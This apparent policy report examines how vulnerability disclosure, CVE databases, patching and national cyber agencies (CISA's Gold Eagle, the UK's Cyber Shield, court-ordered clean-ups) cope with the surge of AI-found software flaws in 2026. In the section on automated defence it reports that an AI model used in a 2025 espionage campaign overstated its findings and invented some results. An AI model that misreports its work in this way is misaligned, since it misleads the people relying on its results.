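Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in the software of an electric car charger. The model may have misread the code, so the researcher checks that the flaw is real before reporting it privately to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, a national CERT can step in. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a slide deck from the car-charging industry, describes how CISA's team does this. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case and puts the researcher in touch with the manufacturer, preferably through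 VINCE, an online platform run by the university institute that also runs CERT/CC. The analyst then asks the manufacturer to confirm the flaw, and a laboratory can assess its impact if necessary.

This goes faster if the manufacturer already has someone whose job is to receive such reports. In July, CISA worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Japanese, Dutch and British agencies to publish a guide to setting up a program for this, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

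While the manufacturer writes the fix, a CVE numbering authority, often the manufacturer itself, gives the flaw its public number and usually a severity score. The record also goes into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is run by the standards agency NIST. NIST staff have traditionally added their own severity score and a machine-readable list of the affected products, which many scanning tools use to tell owners what to patch.

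| Step | Who does it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the flaw is real | Finder, then maker; sometimes a CERT | Easier as models improved, but still slower than finding |
| Write the fix | Maker, or volunteers for much open-source software | Large backlog in open source |
| Assign a CVE number | Numbering authority, often the maker | Volume more than doubled |
| Add severity and product data | Numbering authority and NVD | NVD stopped analysing every flaw |
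| Publish | Maker, by agreement with the finder | Record monthly batches |
| Install | Owner | More updates for teams that were already late |

### A backlog in invented numbers

If a coordinating team receives 500 reports a week and can handle 200, its queue grows by 300 a week and reaches 3,600 after twelve weeks. A report that arrives then and waits its turn will get attention about 18 weeks later, which is roughly the shortest estimate of how long open-weight models need to catch up with the best closed ones.

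Suppose 5% of the reports describe dangerous flaws, and sorting a report takes a tenth as long as handling it.

| What the team does | Reports to handle per week | Handled per week | Waiting after 12 weeks | Dangerous ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes reports in order of arrival | 500 | 200 | 3,600 | 180 |
| Hires half as many people again | 500 | 300 | 2,400 | 120 |
| Lets software remove duplicates (40% of reports) | 300 | 200 | 1,200 | 60 |
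| Sorts by hand and takes the worst first | 500 | 150 | 4,200 | 0 |
| Removes duplicates and hires | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by hand takes a quarter of the team's time, which makes the queue longer, but no dangerous report has to wait if the sorters make no mistakes. If they misjudged one dangerous report in ten, up to 30 such reports would be stuck in the queue after twelve weeks, and nobody would be looking for them.

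Clearing one queue can also lengthen the next. The team in the last row would pass on 300 confirmed flaws a week. If software makers could fix only 150 a week, they would have 1,800 left to fix after twelve weeks. That is arguably worse than a backlog of unchecked reports, because a thief who stole the confirmed list would not have to work out which flaws were real.

### Where reports piled up in 2026

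The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The tracking website CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, which raised its daily average from about 132 to 308.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. VulnCheck directly credits Anthropic with only 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That figure understates Project Glasswing's contribution, because its members publish many findings under their own names. Even so, much of the surge probably came from people using models that anyone could buy or download, and restricting a single model would not have prevented it.

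The NVD was already struggling. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It still lists them all, but marks those outside its priority groups "Not Scheduled", along with the whole backlog from before 1 March except for flaws in the KEV catalogue. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST would also stop routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had supplied one. When that authority is the product's maker, the maker's score now often goes without a routine check, and the maker has some reason to score its own flaws low.

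Owners can email NIST to request an analysis, which is reasonable for a bank but no use to a clinic that doesn't know the flaw exists. US federal agencies are better placed because CISA publishes the information they need to set their deadlines. Both NIST and CISA are working on improvements. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

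In November MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme with US government funding, admitted that 87% of its own recent records had inaccurate publication times, though it issues only some of all CVE records. It plans to retire the system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An error of a few hours could matter a good deal to an estimate like the 20 hours from publication to exploit, but it would not have mattered when attackers took weeks.

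Software makers with large security teams released fixes in bulk. Microsoft's monthly release covered 80 flaws in November 2025 (Ullrich, 2025, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025*), 570 in July 2026 (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*) and 418 in August 2026 (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). Attackers were already using one of the November flaws and one of the August flaws. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into a single cumulative update, so installing it is about as much work for 418 flaws as for 80. Owners with equipment from fifty suppliers are under more strain, because each supplier issues its own patches more often.

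### The load on volunteers

Much of the software that companies depend on is maintained by volunteers who have no security team and cannot hire staff. By late May, they and other open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic does not seem to have published a later count. The 442 CVE records suggest that many more of its findings now have fixes, since finders normally wait for a fix before publishing. But the records cover flaws of every severity, and some fixed flaws never get a CVE number.

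Suppose a volunteer maintainer has five free hours a week and needs three to understand, fix and test each flaw. Five reports will take three weeks. If each came with a tested patch that took an hour to review, they would take one. A coordinator can therefore help more by insisting on patches than by forwarding reports faster. AI models can write many of these patches, but the volunteer still has to read them, because a bad fix would reach everyone who uses the software.

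Funding could also give volunteers more time to fix flaws. IAPS points to Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws and maintainers for fixing them. Paying only the researchers would lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. IAPS also worries that a researcher who spends thousands of dollars on computing can earn more by selling a serious flaw to a criminal or a government than by reporting it to a project that pays little or nothing.

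### The American clearinghouse

The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that participants did not duplicate each other's work. It was also to confirm flaws and decide which patches should go out first.

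The White House (2026) announced the resulting project, Gold Eagle, in July. It said the project had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, and would use the government's existing authorities and resources.

In August, CISA described something narrower, in which Gold Eagle helps sort incoming reports and remove duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then lead to a case in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Anyone with an ordinary report should keep using VINCE directly, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Gold Eagle's role matches the row of the invented example in which software removes duplicates. This helps, but CERT/CC's analysts still have to handle the remaining reports.

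CERT/CC may have too few analysts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that it did not have the money for enough of them and that reports could wait weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", and doubted that the Treasury had the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC had built over decades.

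Others thought the project redundant. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead of building something new. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expected people who find flaws to keep reporting them to the software's maker first, and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination. These critics all have a stake. Chainguard has set up its own coordination project, Athena, alongside the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, and Moussouris's firm advises organisations on handling reports. But the staffing objection doesn't depend on who makes it, and the cuts at CISA strengthen it.

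Companies also have to be willing to share information about flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US government agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that it was unclear what legal protection a company would get for reporting a flaw it had not yet fixed (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). Wiley Rein advised companies to look first to a 2015 information-sharing law for protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

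Gold Eagle seems most likely to help with passing on what the government knows. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, is taking part and will forward what is relevant to its members, according to *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). This could help small utilities, which cannot read 300 new CVE records a day but can act on two that someone has picked out as relevant to their pumps.

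By early December the government did not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many were duplicates or how many flaws vendors had fixed as a result. Moussouris had asked for a baseline in August, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Publishing the median time from a report to a vendor fix, before and after July, would be a good start.

### The European reporting duty and database

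The EU legally requires makers to report exploited flaws in their products, while the United States relies on volunteers. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker files all of these on one platform, which sends them to ENISA and to the CSIRT that coordinates disclosure in the maker's home country. That CSIRT forwards the notice to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, though it can delay doing so on security grounds. The duty also covers products sold before the Act.

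The duty does little about the surge itself, because it covers only severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. A company whose AI model finds 500 unexploited flaws in its own code does not have to report them. This limit keeps the number of reports manageable. If attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, the share VulnCheck has found, the 97,664 records would lead to fewer than 1,400 reports even if every maker sold in Europe. China's two-day reporting rule also covers unexploited flaws, which gives its government early knowledge of many that nobody has fixed.

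Security experts objected to the European duty for a similar reason while the Act was under negotiation. A notice sent within 24 hours often describes a flaw that has no patch, and it may reach many national teams. The right to delay partly addresses this concern. Early notice also lets a CSIRT at least tell owners to disconnect the product before a patch is ready.

ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, which NIS2 required and ENISA opened in May 2025. It gives flaws a European identifier alongside the CVE number and includes advisories from national CSIRTs. Europe could use it if the American databases faltered, as seemed possible in April 2025, when the contract for running the CVE programme nearly lapsed. But it is not yet an independent source on attacks, since nearly all the flaws it listed as exploited came from CISA's KEV catalogue when Mayoral-Vilches checked. The new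 reporting duty may change that, because makers' reports will give ENISA evidence that CISA does not have.

### Is the "patch wave" advice any good?

The NCSC attributed the expected wave of patches to technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. In May it advised organisations to switch on automatic updates, rank the remaining patches by risk and replace unsupported systems.

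The advice on automatic updates is the strongest. Automatic updates cost very little and make the number of flaws almost irrelevant to the owner. But faulty patches also install automatically, so a hospital might sensibly let its office laptops update overnight and test the updates for its scanners first.

Ranking flaws by risk has become harder since the NCSC gave that advice, because the number of flaws has grown while the NVD analyses a smaller share of them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that severity scores are not enough and that teams need to know which flaws attackers use, which of their systems are exposed and how much harm a break-in would do. System owners can work out the last two themselves, but they need outside information to learn which flaws attackers use. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, attackers would use about six of Microsoft's 418 August flaws, and nobody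 can identify all six in August. A small team can reasonably start with flaws on the KEV list and flaws in systems that outsiders can reach, and leave the rest for the next update.

The word "wave" may mislead, since it suggests the work will pass. Imagine a program with 1,000 old flaws, whose owners fix 50 flaws a week while new code adds 10. The old flaws run out after 25 weeks, and patches drop from 50 a week to 10. If a better model then finds 500 old flaws that earlier models missed, the high rate lasts about twelve weeks longer. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, owners may not see a lull for years. Overtime makes sense for a short surge, but automation and having fewer systems to patch help however long it lasts. The NCSC's advice leans towards these lasting measures, so it is sound even if the work doesn't pass.

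### Does publishing many flaws at once help attackers?

IAPS fears that faster discovery could leave millions more systems vulnerable. Attackers can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and owners who are already behind on patching will fall further behind. Supporters of quick publication reply that the flaws already existed and that attackers with a good model would find them anyway.

The figures for 2026 partly support each side. According to VulnCheck, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. If so, the number they exploit roughly doubled along with the number published, from about 670 to 1,370. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than in the same period of 2025, which is a much smaller rise than in publication. Mosk found no clear change in the number of exploited flaws at the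 Glasswing firms. The figures don't show that publishing more flaws caused either rise, because attackers also got better tools during the year and CISA's catalogue includes old flaws.

Whether software makers should publish fixes all at once or spread them out probably depends on how owners install them. If 500 flaws are all in Windows and their fixes are published together, owners can install them in a single update. But if a hospital runs 100 products whose makers all publish fixes in the same week, and its staff can install ten a week, the last products will stay vulnerable for ten weeks after their flaws become public. If the makers spread their announcements evenly over those ten weeks, the staff could install each fix within a week of its release.

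Spreading out announcements leaves the flaw announced last unfixed everywhere in the meantime, including on machines that would have updated themselves on the first night. The delay matters more when an attacker is likely to find the same flaw independently, and that becomes likelier as open-weight models catch up. So it probably makes sense to publish fixes that install themselves at once. Where owners have to install fixes by hand, a national CERT could ask a few makers whose products run in the same hospitals to avoid announcing in the same week, and it could shorten the gaps between announcements as attackers' models improve.

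## Agencies that block, clean up or repair systems themselves

Owners who already have more patches than they can install gain little from another warning to hurry. Some tools work without the owner having to do anything. An agency can get internet providers to block a malicious address, or get a hosting company to remove a fake website. A provider can disconnect an infected customer, and police with a court order can delete malicious code from infected computers or take over the servers that attackers use. Permission is generally harder to get the more a tool interferes with the owner's systems, and so far none of these tools installs the missing patch.

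### Blocking addresses and removing fake sites

The UK's main programme of this kind is Active Cyber Defence, which the NCSC launched in 2017. According to the NCSC's *ACD* (2023), it aims to protect most people from most of the harm caused by most attacks, in a relatively automated way. It targets commodity attacks, the simple kind that criminals send to everybody.

One of the NCSC's services is protective DNS. When someone opens a website, their computer first asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server to translate the site's name into a numeric address. A protective DNS server refuses to translate names on a list of malicious ones. According to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report on the programme's third year, this also stops malware already on a network from contacting its operator. Public bodies choose to use the service and point their own computers at it, so no court or regulator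 has to approve.

Since May 2024, a related service, Share and Defend, has brought the same protection to households. The NCSC collects malicious domain names from the public, security companies and its own takedowns, and passes them to internet providers such as BT, which filter them for their customers. Customers are protected without having to do anything, but only if their provider cooperates.

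In 2017 the NCSC stopped about 54 million attacks and took down more than 120,000 fake websites, according to Banerjee (2018). Share and Defend has blocked about a billion attempts to reach malicious sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. But the number of blocked requests can be much larger than the number of crimes prevented. A computer whose malware looks up its operator's address once a minute makes more than 500,000 requests a year, so fewer than 2,000 such computers could account for a billion blocks in a year. Many of the people who clicked on a phishing link would also have noticed the fraud before typing in a password.

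Blocking fails when a malicious domain name is too new to be on the list, when malware connects directly to a numeric address, or when a user's browser uses a different DNS server. It also does little against the attacks that worry agencies most in 2026. An AI agent that breaks into a firewall connects from outside, so the victim's systems don't look up a malicious name. A block can help only later, if the intruder's software has to connect to a listed domain.

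The takedown service finds malicious sites and asks the host or owner to remove them. It depends on their cooperation, and Stivala and colleagues found in interviews that they usually cooperate over phishing pages. The UK hosted 5% of the world's phishing addresses in 2016 and now hosts 1% to 2%, according to Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection*. Netcraft runs the service for the NCSC, so it has an interest in the figure. A bigger problem is that the UK's share can fall while its number of phishing addresses rises. If the worldwide number had quadrupled from one million to four million, a fall from 5% to 1.5% would mean a rise from 50,000 to 60,000 in the UK. Criminals can also move to a host in another country and keep defrauding people in Britain. The fall is still good evidence that British hosts have become less convenient for criminals.

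### Cutting off infected customers

An internet provider can quarantine a customer whose device is infected or vulnerable. The customer can then reach only a page that explains the problem and the few sites needed to fix it. The provider's contract with the customer usually allows this, and a national agency can help by supplying the list of affected addresses.

Çetin and colleagues studied 1,688 home customers of a medium-sized provider in 2019 who were running services that criminals could misuse to flood other networks with traffic. Of those placed in quarantine, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. Many machines in the last group had probably just gone offline. Customers could release themselves from quarantine without fixing anything, so the quarantine page seems to have worked mainly because nobody could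 overlook it.

The same research group found a larger gap between quarantine and email in a second experiment that year, with 220 customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai malware. Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while emails made no observable difference. Among customers who received no notice, between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared, perhaps because restarting a device removes Mirai. Only about 5% of the customers who got rid of Mirai were infected again in the next five months.

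Both experiments involved home customers, who can usually manage for an evening without the internet. Quarantining a clinic could cut off its phones and prescriptions, which would be worse than many of the attacks the quarantine was meant to prevent. The provider also pays for support calls and risks losing the customer, so it has little reason to use quarantine widely unless a government pays or requires it to.

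### Deleting malicious code by court order

In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to break into thousands of organisations. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them return even after the owner had patched the server. Microsoft released its patches on 2 March. On 13 April the US Justice Department announced that a federal court in Texas had authorised the FBI to remove web shells from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them.

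The FBI connected to each web shell the hackers had installed, copied it as evidence, and used it to send the server a command to delete that one file. It then tried to email the owners, who had not known about the operation beforehand. The legal basis was a 2016 change to a federal rule of criminal procedure, which lets a single judge approve remote searches of computers across the country if hackers have damaged machines in at least five judicial districts.

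The FBI did not install Microsoft's patches or look for other malware, so a server could still be vulnerable after the web shell was removed. In an operation against Chinese state hackers, announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers and changed their settings to keep the hackers out, but restarting a router undid the changes and left it vulnerable again. Most of those routers were so old that their makers no longer issued updates. In another operation, which ended in January 2025, the FBI removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks by sending a self-delete command built into the malware.

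Court-ordered clean-up therefore works best when many machines carry the same malicious program and investigators know exactly how to remove it. An AI agent that writes a slightly different tool for each victim would make clean-up harder. Clean-up also comes late, and a six-week operation can only limit the damage from attackers who need an average of 20 hours.

### Taking over attackers' servers

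Criminals who control thousands of infected computers usually send them commands through a smaller number of servers. Police can seize these servers or redirect the infected computers to police servers. To do this, the police need a court order in each country where a server is located, or the help of the company that hosts it.

In January 2021 police forces from several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a malware network that had infected about 1.6 million computers. They used the servers to send out a file that removed Emotet from victims' machines that April. Emotet was back by November. Ten months of relief was still valuable to victims, but a takedown like this doesn't fix the weaknesses through which they were infected, and criminals who haven't been arrested can rebuild. AI will probably shorten the relief from such takedowns, because a model can help attackers set up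 new servers quickly, and there is no central service to shut down when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that allows the police, and in serious cases the military, to break into an attacker's server and disable it, even if it is abroad. An independent committee must normally approve this in advance. The government may also analyse technical data, such as IP addresses, from internet traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan. To respect the constitution's protection of private communications, the law does not cover the content of messages or purely domestic traffic.

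The power to disable servers had to take effect within 18 months of the law's promulgation, by late November 2026, and the analysis of traffic is due by late 2027. The government does not appear to have announced any use of the power to disable servers yet. The main danger is harming an uninvolved party, because attackers often work through hacked machines that belong to somebody else. A server that Japan disables could be running a small foreign company's bookkeeping.

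### Cyber Shield

The UK's plan, Cyber Shield, goes beyond blocking and clean-up to repair. A minister first mentioned it in April 2026, and the NCSC, which is developing it with DSIT, set out the design in July. "Red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in a network while "blue" agents defended it, both under the control of the organisation that owns the network. The plan therefore relies on the owner's consent rather than a judge's permission, and would leave an owner who never answers the NCSC's letters as unprotected as before.

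The NCSC lists six functions Cyber Shield needs, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. Scanning British networks, the least ambitious of the six, already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The other entries in the second column are judgements based on the services the NCSC already runs.

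| Planned function | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliable agents that can safely change live systems | Nothing ready for use |
| Agents under separate owners' control that work together securely | Nothing ready for use |
| Automated discovery and repair of flaws | Discovery works; autonomous repair does not |
| Sharing of insights between organisations | Some, through Early Warning and Share and Defend |
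| Scanning of critical UK addresses | Yes, in some form |
| Rapid nationwide blocking, for example of malicious domains | Mostly, through Share and Defend |

The functions closest to being ready need little AI and change nothing on an owner's machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acknowledged that some of the others depend on significant progress in research. It plans to find weaknesses first and move to automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. CPO Magazine described automated mitigation as a much longer-term goal.

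The July announcement included no timetable. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had described a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. That could mean 2031, about four years after the NCSC expects attackers to have open-weight models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Government and critical sectors such as energy, water and health care would be covered first. A version that companies could buy would follow, so a small accountancy firm is unlikely to get help from Cyber Shield this decade.

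Security companies welcomed the plan but doubted that its future users were ready for it. Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed to old equipment, slow patching and cost, particularly for public bodies. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would deal with everything a national scanner found, or whether the findings would "disappear into the abyss". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration tests at CybaVerse, said his team often found weak passwords, poorly enforced two-factor login and misconfigured systems, as well as missing patches. A critic quoted in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) questioned autonomous repair on networks whose operators cannot manage a basic patching cycle. These firms sell the basic security measures they recommend, but Marriott's question is still a good one, because in 2026 software makers and owners already had more confirmed flaws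 than they could fix.

### Why attack is easier to automate

In a September NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, the agency's Dave Chismon argued carefully against relying on automated defence. He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

The technical side of hacking suits AI because an attacking model gets immediate feedback on, for example, whether its malware has connected back to its operator. A failed attempt usually has few consequences, so the model can keep trying. But a defender who patches a server sees nothing happen, whether the patch stopped an attack or no attack was coming.

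Mistakes are also worse for defenders than for attackers, because defenders work on live systems. If a patch takes down the VPN (the secure connection that staff use to work remotely), someone has to answer for it. Martin wrote that a botched repair looks much like an attack to some board members, except that they can call the defender to complain.

The "political" problems are those that delay such repairs even when everyone knows what to do. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary for small businesses, repeats the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server and agreeing on a time to install patches. An AI product cannot approve a budget, but Heaton thinks a director could settle some of these matters in an afternoon.

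### Two actions, five factors

Chismon suggested that defenders start with low-risk uses of automation, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts, and offered five factors for judging anything riskier: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that AI agents suit repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks. The table puts each factor as a question and applies it to two actions that an agency might want to automate.

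| Factor | Blocking a malicious web address nationally | Patching a hospital's records server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems does it touch? | Millions of customers' connections | One server and the programs that depend on it |
| Impact: how bad is a mistake? | One harmless site becomes unreachable | Staff may be unable to see patients' records |
| Criticality: how essential is what it touches? | Usually low, but high for a bank or a pharmacy | High |
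| Predictability: can anyone foresee the result? | Yes, the name stops working | Only partly, since old software may react badly |
| Reversibility: how quickly can somebody undo it? | Usually within hours | Hours with a tested backup, perhaps days without |

Blocking does better on every factor except reach, which is why the NCSC has been able to automate so much of it since 2017. But if a service blocked 10,000 new domain names a day and got one in a thousand wrong, it would block ten legitimate sites a day for all its users. The agency could keep a list of essential sites that only a person may block, and give the owners of other sites a quick way to complain.

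The hospital's best option is to make installing the patch less risky before automating it. An AI agent could install the patch on a copy of the server and check that the main programs still run. A technician would then approve the real installation, which would start with a backup machine. If the hospital has no copy and no backup machine, the agent should only recommend the patch.

How long to wait for such checks depends on how likely a break-in is in the meantime. Suppose an exposed server has a 0.2% chance of a break-in each day, testing a patch takes five days, and an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage. Waiting for the test then carries about a 1% risk of a break-in, so patching at once makes sense only if a break-in would do more than twice as much harm as an outage. If better attack tools raise the daily chance to 1%, waiting carries a risk of about 5%, and patching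 at once is better even if a break-in would do only half as much harm as an outage. The case for automatic patching therefore gets stronger as attackers speed up, even if defensive AI does not improve. Chismon's point about accountability helps explain why hospitals may still wait. Whoever installs a patch that causes an outage is easy to identify, but nobody in particular is blamed for the extra days of testing that leave a server exposed.

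### Can automated defence catch up?

AISI and the NCSC themselves took a more hopeful view in a joint post earlier in 2026. AISI's summary describes the post as considering how AI could bring "game-changing improvements" to defence. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece, argues that defenders can copy the attackers' methods, and points to agents that find flaws better than individual researchers do. This is true, but finding flaws is the part of defence most like attack, because the agent can test whether an exploit works. Success at finding flaws is little evidence that agents can change a live system safely.

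A better reply is that attackers don't always get a clear signal either. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, an AI model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets. But it overstated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its results by hand, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in all twelve attempts without human help. If models could overcome that weakness in attack so quickly, they may do the same in defence.

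Defenders can also get a clear signal of whether a patch works, because they own the system and can build a copy for testing. An agent can run the known exploit on the copy before and after patching to see whether the hole has closed, then check that software such as the payroll program still works. If a test goes wrong, the agent can wipe the copy and start again. This answers much of Chismon's objection for standard office software, which millions of organisations run in nearly the same form. It helps less with equipment that nobody can copy, such as a hospital scanner, and a copy will miss the forgotten machines that attackers often find first.

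The limited experimental evidence supports Chismon's position for now. In the competition that Mayoral-Vilches cited, defending agents lost their clear lead once they also had to stop every intrusion and keep their systems running. Chismon described making autonomous defence safe enough to use as an unsolved problem, and promised a research agenda on it. That agenda may be the chapter on AI that the NCSC added to its list of open research problems in October.

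In the meantime, organisations can widen an agent's powers one kind of action at a time. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes recording for each task how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, and when the permission expires. For example, a water company might let an agent block suspicious logins on its own for three months, with the head of IT answerable for mistakes, but require a technician's approval before the agent changes anything that controls a pump. If the agent stops forty intruders and locks out two engineers, the company has a reason to renew the permission. The expiry date also helps if the agent gets worse after an update, because someone has to check its record before renewing the permission.

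## How capacity differs between states

Cyber Shield is a plan for a country that already has a large cyber agency, internet providers that cooperate with it, and its own AI testers. Most countries have much less, and even the simpler tools need staff to run them.

An agency's capacity depends on its staff, money, legal powers, data on the country's networks, contacts who trust it, and access to capable AI models. Having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, a team that knows which machines are vulnerable cannot warn their owners if it doesn't know how to reach them.

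### What each tool needs

The table gives a rough minimum for each tool, judged from how existing programmes work. A large country would need far more.

| Tool | Staff and money | Legal powers | Data on networks | Trusted contacts | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | One or two analysts | None | None | Journalists and IT suppliers | None; other states publish test results |
| Notices to owners | A few people, some on call at night | Permission to use scan data | Exposed addresses matched to owners | A named person at each important organisation | None |
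| Orders | Staff to set deadlines and check results | A law that binds the recipients | Reports from the bodies under orders | An official responsible in each body | None |
| Certification | A few people; applicants' fees can pay the assessors | None if voluntary | None | Competent assessors | Useful for deciding when to revise the controls |
| Coordinated disclosure | One or two technical analysts | Legal protection for people who report flaws | Knowledge of which products the country uses | Software makers and foreign CERTs | Useful for checking reports |
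| Direct action | Engineers around the clock | Consent, a contract or a court order | Up-to-date lists of malicious addresses | Internet providers and police | Needed only for automated repair |

Access to models matters less than the past year's headlines suggest, because most of these tools work without it. Every tool needs staff and contacts, which take the longest to build. A government can buy a scanner in a month, but an agency may have to work with a hospital technician for several years before the technician will answer its calls at midnight.

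### How states compare

The widest comparison is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It scores 194 countries on their laws, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and international cooperation. Its data date from 2023 and 2024, but it is the latest edition. ITU sent out its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) only in April.

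In the 2024 index, 139 countries had an active incident response team and 55 (28%) did not. Since 161 countries had a cyber security agency, at least 22 had an agency but no active team. Only 83 countries worked with a regional association of such teams, so at least 56 had a team but no regional network to ask for help. Ninety countries had no regulations on critical infrastructure, so their agencies would have had little legal basis for ordering a power company to patch its systems.

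Shadowserver sends free data reports to national teams covering 175 countries, 36 more than ITU counted with an active team. The two organisations may count territories differently, and a team can sign up for reports before it is fully working. Still, some of the reports probably go unread because nobody has time for them.

The average score in ITU's index rose by 27% between the 2020 and 2024 editions, to 65.7 out of 100. The index measures commitments, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better security. ITU compiled it by reviewing more than 30,000 web addresses and 1,000 PDF files, which can confirm that a law, strategy or team exists but not that the team responds to incidents. The 132 countries with a national strategy earned points for having one, whether or not they had carried it out.

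The results can therefore look odd. Tanzania was in the top of the index's five tiers and Canada in the second, though few people would expect Tanzania to cope better than Canada with a wave of AI attacks. The United States was also in the top tier. A country keeps most of its points even if its cyber agency loses a third of its staff, because its laws and strategy are still in place.

ITU acknowledges this in the foreword to the index, which describes making these efforts effective as the next step for governments. It also found a "cybercapacity gap" in skills, staffing, equipment and funding in every region. A better index could use outside scans, which already cover most of the world, to record how long each country's owners took to secure half of their exposed systems for each flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue. This would favour countries where a few big hosting companies run most servers,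 but a new strategy document would not raise a country's score.

### Maturity models and free tools

The Security Incident Management Maturity Model, or SIM3, assesses a single team rather than a whole country. It covers more than 40 items on the team's organisation, people, tools and processes, and gives each a level from 0 to 4. At level 0 nobody has thought about the item. At level 1 the staff know what to do but have not written it down. At level 2 they have written it down, at level 3 the head of the team has approved the document, and at level 4 somebody above the head of the team regularly checks it.

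SIM3 assesses how a team works in much more detail than the ITU index does, and it shows the team what to improve next. But its levels mostly measure how formal a practice is. Suppose three analysts in one country know every hospital IT manager's mobile number by heart, while a team in another country has an approved contact list that is two years old and half wrong. The first team is at level 1 for this item and the second is at level 3, yet the first would respond better to an incident tonight. It would lose that advantage when the analysts changed jobs, which is why it helps to write the contacts down.

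Kassim, Li and Arief found that national teams routinely use public data and free tools. For their later study, *Understanding How National CSIRTs Evaluate Cyber Incident Response Tools and Data* (2023), they held seven online focus groups with 20 staff members from 15 national teams in Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, Europe and the Americas. The participants agreed that they should evaluate their tools and data systematically, but no generally accepted procedure for doing so existed.

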